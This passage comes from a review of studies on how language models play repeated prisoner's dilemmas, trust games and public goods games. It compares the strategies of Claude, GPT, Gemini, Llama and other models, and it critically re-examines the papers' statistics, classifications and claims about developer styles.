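| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so they would be almost impossible to tell apart in a game where both players keep cooperating. They differ most in what they do after they defect and the other player cooperates. Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, GPT-4o and Gemini keep defecting, and GPT-5 is split between the two.

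The counts look more precise than they are. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, so 50 identical answers to one prompt are not much better evidence than one answer. A count like Llama's 28 may mean only that the two letters were almost equally likely and tiny variations in the computation determined which one the model gave. L also always stood for cooperation and came first, so a bias towards the first option would look like cooperation. The strategy names are applied loosely too. Gemini's 21 out of 50 after mutual defection counts as win-stay lose-shift here, but the same number counts as grim trigger in another of the paper's experiments.

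### Partners, rivals and the weakness of Forgiver

The five numbers are enough to calculate how a strategy would do against any opponent, including those it has never played. Pal and colleagues used these calculations to sort the strategies into classes.

A strategy is in equilibrium with itself if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it would. A **partner** meets this condition and also cooperates fully with its copy. A **rival** never earns less than any opponent it plays. Most strategies are neither. Always defecting is a rival strategy, since nobody can take advantage of a player who never cooperates, but it is not a partner, because two such players never cooperate with each other and earn only 1 each per round.

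Checking whether a memory-1 strategy is an equilibrium takes only 32 comparisons, even though there are infinitely many possible opponents. A mathematical result guarantees that if any opponent can do better against the strategy, then one of the 32 memory-1 strategies without randomness can too.

In an endless game, all five models' strategies were partners. If the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama were still in equilibrium. Forgiver shows why so small a change matters. Here it plays against someone who always defects:

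| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiver plays | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Forgiver earns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector earns | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The defector averages 3 a round if this goes on for ever. That is exactly what it would have earned by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting and Forgiver is in equilibrium. (Forgiver itself does terribly, averaging 0.5. Equilibrium means only that the opponent has no reason to defect, not that Forgiver is safe if it does.)

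Now suppose the game may stop. The 5 always comes before the 1, so some games end after the defector has collected the 5 and before it gets the 1. If the chance of another round is δ, the second round of each pair counts only δ times as much as the first, and the defector's average is

(5 + δ) / (1 + δ).

This equals 3 when δ is 1 and is larger for any smaller δ, reaching 3.01 when the stopping probability is 1% and 3.67 when it is 50%. The defector now does better than a cooperator, and Forgiver is no longer in equilibrium.

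The result depends on the payoffs. In general Forgiver deters a constant defector when T + δP is no more than R + δR, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so Forgiver is not in equilibrium if there is any chance of the game stopping. If the temptation payoff had been 4 instead of 5, Forgiver would have been in equilibrium whenever δ was at least one half. At a 1% stopping probability, though, only 2% of a million random memory-1 opponents did better against Claude's strategy than a copy of it would have, compared with about half at 20%.

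### Shorter games and more expensive cooperation

The original prompt said only that the game would last "several rounds". Pal and colleagues then stated the probability w that the game would stop after each round, using values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. As w rises, the average length of the game falls from 100 rounds to two, so defecting puts less future cooperation at risk.

Claude's answers did not change. Llama became less forgiving as soon as the prompt mentioned stopping, and played grim trigger or something very close to it at all four values. GPT-4o always opened with cooperation, but its response to mutual defection varied without a clear pattern. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction. Gemini opened with cooperation 49 times out of 50 at w = 0.01, and either 10 or 23 times at w = 0.5 (two of the paper's tables disagree). The number of times GPT-5 returned to cooperation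 after defecting on a cooperator fell from 43 to 9.

The researchers treat a failure to adjust as a fault. That is right for Claude, because a defector gains more from Forgiver when the game is shorter. Llama is harder to fault, because grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy whenever δ is at least one half. All four values they tested met that condition, so Llama did not need to adjust. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted sensibly, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values.

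In another experiment, each time a player cooperated, that player lost x points and the other gained 10. When x is 0, the cooperating player loses nothing, and when x is 10, cooperation only moves points from one player to the other. For values of x in between, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation gets harder to sustain as x rises.

Gemini opened with cooperation all 50 times at a cost of 0 but only five times at a cost of 9. After mutual defection, GPT-5 almost always cooperated at costs of 3 or less and about half the time at a cost of 9. Claude played Forgiver at every cost from 0 to 9. Llama responded erratically to a defection, cooperating 13 times at a cost of 2, 30 times at 3 and five times at 5. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time at a cost of 10, where it no longer benefits the pair.

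Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five inferred strategies would score against one another and against copies of themselves in 15 versions of the game. They report that Claude won 12 and finished in the top three every time. This doesn't match their supplementary tables, where Claude comes first in seven of the 15, including two ties, and last when the stopping probability is 0.5 and when the cost of cooperation is 9. Gemini, the most suspicious of the five, wins both of those. Forgiver does well in long games when the cost of cooperation is low, as the theory predicts.

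### How much of the past a model sees

An agent in real use would normally see more than one past round, and its strategy may change as a result. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude became less forgiving. It always defected if the other player had defected on it two rounds earlier, even though both had cooperated since. GPT-5 nearly always cooperated after a defection that it had provoked by defecting on the other player the round before.

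Llama, by contrast, became very lenient. It reliably stopped cooperating only when the other player had defected twice in a row. From these counts, I estimate that an opponent who defected every second round would average about 3.7 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested much longer histories in *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) play four games for up to 500 rounds, and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. In the prompt, they gave a 99% chance of another round and told the models to maximise their long-run payoff. The models reasoned in writing before each choice. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the simplified trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used.

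In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated, whether they saw one round of history or more. The table shows the two exceptions, and two models whose cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

| Cooperation rate by number of past rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 85% |
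| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 100% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but the effect was less uniform than that sounds. The 18 are all the combinations in which cooperation did not stay at 95% or above. They include Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80.

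Part of the explanation may be that a short window soon drops old defections from view, which has the same effect as forgiving them. Suppose each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds. A two-round window then contains at least one defection about 4% of the time, and an 80-round window about 80% of the time. With the longer window, a model that holds any visible defection against its partner would usually have a reason to defect.

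In one experiment, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, so the content of the history had caused the drop in cooperation, not the length of the prompt.

The evidence about written reasoning is more mixed. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it didn't. But even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% with two rounds visible to 25% with 80. Gemma-3-12B almost never cooperated in the public goods game unless it reasoned.

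Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the future from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose to at least 96% in all four games. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning and not for the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

These results are nearly the reverse of those for Llama 2 in 2024, which became more cooperative when it was shown a long history of defection. Llama 2 seems to have been unable to use a long record, while several newer models use it but are too unforgiving. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many rounds the model could see.

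### A known tenth round

Pal and colleagues also had the models play real games, with the full history in the prompt. Each model played one game against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. When the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, and the other models never defected.

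GPT-5 therefore earned 32 points against each of the other four models, which each earned 27. Pal and colleagues point out that no model used backward induction, but defecting from round one would have been a mistake against these opponents. The other four models' mistake was cooperating in round ten.

At least some of them were capable of the necessary reasoning. In a separate test with a single round and no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected 50 times out of 50, while Gemini cooperated eight times and Llama all 50 times. The last round of a ten-round game offers the same incentives, but Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in it. GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting, which may have helped it connect the two cases, though Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and did not connect them.

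### One-sentence instructions

The last experiment added one sentence to the original prompt. In each cell below, the first number is how many times out of 50 the model cooperated in the opening round, and the second is how often it cooperated after the other player had defected.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 0 | 41, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 13 |
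| Try to outscore the other agent (paraphrased) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 11, 0 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Think about winning." | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 49, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Play like a pro." | 50, 0 | 42, 0 | 49, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 50, 50 | 50, 2 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 4 |
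| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 50, 0 | 50, 40 | 50, 26 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 50, 0 | 50, 48 | 50, 3 | 50, 1 | 50, 0 |
| "Be a saint." | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 0 |

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude defect constantly, and Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly. This is more surprising than defection by a model told to exploit its partner, because the player's final reward was already stated in the original prompt to be its total number of points, so the sentence added almost nothing to the description of the game. Gemini and GPT-4o still cooperated only after rounds of mutual cooperation, 12 times out of 50 for Gemini and 15 for GPT-4o. They would seldom have reached mutual cooperation in play, since they never opened with cooperation.

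Telling all five models to maximise their points also lowered their scores. In the calculated tournaments, a strategy's total is the sum of its average payoffs per round against all five strategies, so it scores 15 if every strategy always cooperates. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each scored between 14.5 and 15 with the original prompt, but 6.8 with the instruction to maximise points. GPT-5 and Llama, which still opened with cooperation under that instruction, scored 7.7 and 9.0.

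Some of that drop came from the other models defecting as well. But even if Claude alone had received the instruction and the other four had kept their original strategies, always defecting would have earned it about 10 by the same calculation, still far below the 15 it got by cooperating.

It is unclear why the sentence had this effect. The models may not have treated points as a goal until instructed to, or they may have interpreted the sentence as a request to be selfish. The researchers' standing instruction, "Follow specified goals", could have strengthened either effect. The wording probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues also told their models to maximise their payoff, but added "in the long run", and most of those models cooperated almost without exception in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3.3 was the only model in both studies, so nobody yet knows whether that phrase would have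 kept Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o cooperating.

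## Comparing models from different developers

Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver and GPT-4o played grim trigger. The difference could be specific to those two models, or Anthropic and OpenAI could each have a style shared by all the models they release. If developers do have lasting styles, you could roughly predict how a model will treat a partner from which company built it. Researchers have argued in two studies that such styles exist. In the first, a handful of models played in tournaments, and in the second, 25 models played 38 games.

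### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models and classic strategies play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten programmed strategies. One of the ten, the Bayesian player, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and chooses the best reply. In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent once. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The prompt stated this probability and told the models to maximise their total score and to explain each move before making it. The models made 31,949 moves in all.

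After each phase, the researchers updated the population with a sharpened form of replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than average become more common:

new count = old count × (the strategy's points per move ÷ the average points per move)²

Suppose a strategy has two agents and earns 3.0 points a move when the average is 2.5. Its score is 1.2 times the average, and 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three agents. A strategy whose result is below 0.5 dies out. If rounding changes the total number of agents, the program adds copies of the best scorer or removes copies of the worst.

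| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate | Gemini agents at the end | OpenAI agents at the end | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% stopping | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 | None (all had 2) |
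| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, random player re-added each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian, generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Three developers' models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6 | 3 | Gemini, Bayesian (6 each) |

The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The last tournament started with four copies each of the newer models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and a random player. Claude cooperated 95.8% of the time and finished with five copies.

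The models differed most when each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Matches then lasted 1.33 rounds on average, and δ, the chance of continuing, was 0.25, well below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and took over most of the population, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros credit Gemini with adapting to the short horizon, and its play in the longer games supports that explanation. But the opening move decides almost everything in a match this short. The only other survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, the one programmed strategy that always opens with a defection. No agent was programmed to defect every time, so an agent that did could do well.

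At 25%, the population with the newer models never changed. The researchers call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but the stability may be mostly a result of rounding. A strategy with two agents stays at two if it scores within about 12% of the average, so an unchanged population shows only that all 12 strategies scored about the same. Even the random player kept both its agents. The researchers also write that the older OpenAI model lost agents at 25%, but their table shows it staying at two.

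### How distinctive the styles were

The researchers summarised each model's style by how often it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. In the tournament with models from all three developers, Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63% of the time after its partner had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The ranking is clear, but each model's figure depends on its opponents. GPT-4o mini's figure was 47% here but only 16% in the earlier tournament with the same stopping probability, where most of its opponents were programmed strategies. The gap between Google and OpenAI also shrank between generations. With a 10% stopping probability, the older Gemini model cooperated 18 percentage points less than its OpenAI counterpart, while the newer one cooperated only 2 points less.

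The models' written explanations give some evidence of why they played differently. Two language models, a version of Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, coded a random sample of explanations from all seven tournaments. Among the explanations on which the two agreed, about 95% of those from Gemini players and about 76% of those from OpenAI players mentioned the length of the game. In one rare case, when the match had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini cooperated after calculating that it would last four rounds on average. Dividing 1 by the 25% chance of continuing gives four, but the correct divisor is the 75% chance of stopping. The researchers argue that such mistakes show that the written reasoning drives the choice, since the wrong number would have served no purpose if the choice had already been made.

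Each tournament ran only once, and Claude took part in only one of them. The models were also small, and some were already old at the time. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* notes that stronger models may not follow the same patterns.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) ran a bigger tournament with 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% stopping probability, and each pairing was repeated 20 times. They report that language models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. However, they don't name the models in their account of the experiments, so the results can't be used to compare developers.

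Other parts of the paper are hard to rely on. The abstract says that the models adapted to a change in the opponent's strategy as fast as people or faster, while the introduction says they were slower. In the results table, the models adapted faster (3.7 rounds, against 5.4 for people), but only ten people took part. The table also lists a payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed opponents, with a cooperation rate of 81%. If that payoff is in points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4.

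### Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso ran the broadest comparison. Sixteen models, most of them small, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. Nine models that were more advanced played only the fixed strategies, and they played each strategy once per game.

The cooperation rate below covers ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The last two columns give the rate after rounds in which the other player cooperated and after rounds in which the other player defected.

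| Model | Played other models? | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | Yes | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
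| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Yes | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | No | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
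| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Yes | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| **Others** | | | | |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Yes | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
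| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | Yes | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | Yes | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |

Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 48-fold difference that Affonso reports is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero.

The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. Their coordination scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores for strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90. Strategic depth covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess, where players have to think about what others will think. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for the published cooperation rates. Some of the agreement on coordination is built in, because the score includes matching pennies,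 where players who randomize correctly match half the time whichever models they are.

The cooperation rate can also mislead, because two players can sometimes earn more by cooperating less. Two of the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma raise the temptation payoff, T, to 6 and 7 while leaving R at 3 and S at 0, so they fail the condition 2R > T + S. When T is 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other cooperate only 50% of the time but average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation.

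### Unequal opponents and missing trials

Anthropic's four advanced models cooperated about 30 points more than its two Haiku models, and Affonso suggests that more capable models cooperate more. But the two groups played different opponents. The Haiku models often played models such as GPT-5 nano, which almost never cooperates, while the advanced models played only fixed strategies, many of them friendly. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents.

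The last two columns of the table allow a rough correction for how often each model's opponents cooperated. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to each move the same way, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, closing nearly half of the gap with Opus. This may overcorrect, since a model that reciprocates more reliably also keeps its opponents cooperating. But a real difference remains, as Opus cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and Haiku 69%.

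The trial counts are also inconsistent. Affonso reports 54,560 trials for the 16 smaller models and about 3,300 for the nine advanced ones, yet gives a total of 51,906. The per-model counts add up to 51,906, but with 47,969 for the smaller models and 3,937 for the advanced ones. The nine advanced models should have played the same set of matches, but their counts range from 304 for Gemini 3 Pro to 521 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from which matches are missing.

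### From one generation to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across successive Google models. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. The table below compares only models of the same class that faced the same kind of opponents.

| Class of model | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
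|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI full size | 53.7% (GPT-4.1), 23.0% (GPT-5.3), 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Google Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while cooperation among its full-size models fell and then mostly recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, but its Pro models became less so. Anthropic's cooperation rates barely changed, though the comparison covers only two consecutive releases.

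The paper also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects "33 times more frequently". But 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 nano's. Between the two mini models, cooperation fell to an eighth and defection less than doubled, from about 50% to 94%.

A newer experiment found a different pattern for OpenAI's models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two generations of models playing 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against the same scripted partners. GPT-4o cooperated 42.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%, while Claude stayed at about 57% from version 3.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The newer models had to explain every move and the older ones mostly did not, which may account for part of the change.

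de Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood what they were playing, using a "harmony game" in which cooperating is the dominant action. The older generation cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer one always did. Some of the older models' defections in other games may therefore have been mistakes, and a rise in cooperation from one generation to the next may partly reflect better understanding.

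### Three ways to play the last round

Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt said so. The rates below are for the ten cooperation games together.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
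| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso sorts the models into three types. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, keep cooperating to the end. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate until the last round and then defect. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 nano, hardly ever cooperate.

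The types fit some models poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 halves its cooperation in round 10, which puts it between the first two types. GPT-4.1's cooperation drops as sharply as Gemini 3 Pro's, but GPT-4.1 does not meet the published definition of an exploiter, which requires cooperation above 50% in round 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not meet it either, although the paper describes that model as following the same pattern.

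"Exploiter" is also a loaded name for a player who chooses the move with the higher payoff, as most people do in a known last round. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to treat the last round like any other, since its rate of 57% is the same as in round 9. That average includes games against opponents that had been defecting, so it doesn't mean that Opus picks almost at random.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these games. Claude Sonnet 4's play is consistent with both explanations, since it always defected in a single-round game but cooperated in the final round of a ten-round game.

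The scripted partners in the 20-round experiment provide an independent check. Half of them always rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection. In the last round against these generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner came with a good reputation, and otherwise its choice varied.

The second design therefore reproduced the result for Claude but not Gemini's universal defection. de Melo and colleagues note that someone who knows which model they are facing could time a defection accordingly. The three models' overall cooperation rates were 56.7%, 54.4% and 52.3%, so an average would have hidden this difference.

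### Reciprocity and forgiveness

Most of the 25 models cooperated far more after cooperation than after defection. Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator, close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, close to grim trigger. The two groups differ by only a few percentage points. After a defection, Opus cooperated 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%. Affonso also classes GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, even though it cooperated after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro did.

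The rates also can't show whether a player is using tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The two strategies differ when a partner who once defected has returned to cooperation, and these averages mix such rounds with rounds in which nobody has ever defected.

Anthropic's models do not seem to be consistently forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the evolutionary tournaments, at 63%, but the six newer Claude models forgave between 4% and 9% of the time. Google's models seem more consistently unforgiving. Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave 0–11% of the time across the two studies, and the Gemini 3 models forgave less than 3% of the time.

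Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Affonso wonders whether it learned contrarian reasoning in training, but the same model showed the usual pattern when Pal and colleagues asked it about a single previous round. A simpler explanation is that the model confused the two options. According to the supplement to Affonso's paper, the letter that stood for cooperation could change from one round to the next, so a model that tended to repeat a letter could switch moves by mistake.

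### Offers, demands and trust

The Anthropic models offered 40–50% of the sum in the ultimatum game, at or slightly above the human average of 40%. Affonso says that OpenAI's newest models offered less, without giving a figure.

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand a share of 100 tokens. Each gets what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The Anthropic models demanded 32–41%, which is safe but wasteful against a similar player. If both ask for 41 tokens, 18 go unclaimed. Across all the models that played one another, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% and had no clear connection with cooperation, so a model that cooperates readily in the prisoner's dilemma does not necessarily demand a small share.

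For the trust games, Affonso combines behaviour into an index from 0 to 1. GPT-5 nano had the lowest score (0.03) as well as the lowest cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score (0.66) and the third-highest cooperation rate. The developers' averages line up less well:

| Developer | Trust index | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (one model) | 0.59 | 19.9% |
| Anthropic | 0.57 | 60.2% |
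| Mistral (one model) | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| Alibaba (one model) | 0.45 | 49.4% |
| Google | 0.44 | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.41 | 33.8% |
| OpenAI | 0.40 | 29.6% |

Llama 3.3, Meta's only entry, was among the least cooperative models but gave Meta the highest trust score of any developer. (The cooperation averages here come from the individual models' rates. The paper's own summary gives lower figures for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as 55.2% for Anthropic, which don't match those rates.)

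### How much the developer explains

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability, and cites a supplementary table in support. That table lists averages by developer but does not compare developer with the other factors as predictors.

The published rates allow a partial test of whether models from the same developer cooperate at similar rates. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation among the 25 models. Some of that is automatic, because a developer with only one model accounts for that model's rate perfectly. Shuffling the developers' names at random would give about 25% on average. Without the Anthropic models, the figure drops to about 11%, less than shuffled names would give for the remaining 19. So there is some evidence that Anthropic's models resemble one another, but none that models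 from the same developer do in general.

Affonso found the same thing in the models' written reasoning. When a program grouped the texts by the words they used, the Anthropic models clustered together, while each OpenAI model was closer to another developer's models than to OpenAI's other models. Without the Anthropic models, there was no separation between developers.

He attributes Anthropic's consistency to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. This is conjecture, as he partly acknowledges, because nobody varied the training and measured the result. Constitutional AI also doesn't explain why Anthropic's Haiku models reciprocate much less than Opus.

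In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four Chinese models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A fifth model turned the strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. The strategies then competed in small populations, starting with equal numbers of each type and continuing until one type had taken over.

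With the basic prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that each laboratory sets its models' disposition. But the experiment included only one model from each of these four Chinese laboratories, so the differences could be between individual models rather than laboratories. A footnote gives comparable figures for two Google models, 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which differ by more than any two of the Chinese models.

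A low takeover rate also doesn't mean that a model's strategies are less aggressive. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies failed because they defected constantly and other strategies punished them for it. When the researcher flipped 10% of moves at random, these strategies took over in 44% of runs, the highest rate of the four models.

The experimental set-up can affect cooperation rates more than the developer does. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in the evolutionary tournament with a 10% stopping probability, but 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in the tournament and 50% in Affonso's games. The two studies used different games, opponents and rules for ending a match, so it is unclear which difference lowered the rates.

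None of these comparisons includes a flagship model released since mid-2026. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests two newer small models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but in a group game about avoiding a shared loss, not in the prisoner's dilemma. The rates above changed by 20 points or more between consecutive versions tested, both for OpenAI's full-size models and for Google's Pro models, so they are a poor guide to how either company's current models would play.

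## Reasoning and free-riding in public goods games

In 2025, two research groups reported that language models contribute less to a common pot when they reason more before choosing. This matches what game theory predicts when the game is played once, since keeping your money is the dominant action. A model that reasons longer is more likely to identify that action. But groups of such models can earn less than groups of models that don't identify it.

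### Why keeping the money pays

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave four players 100 points each. Each player either kept the points or put all of them into a group project, which doubled the contributions and split the total equally among the four. A contribution of 100 points therefore gave every player 50, including the contributor.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
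|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
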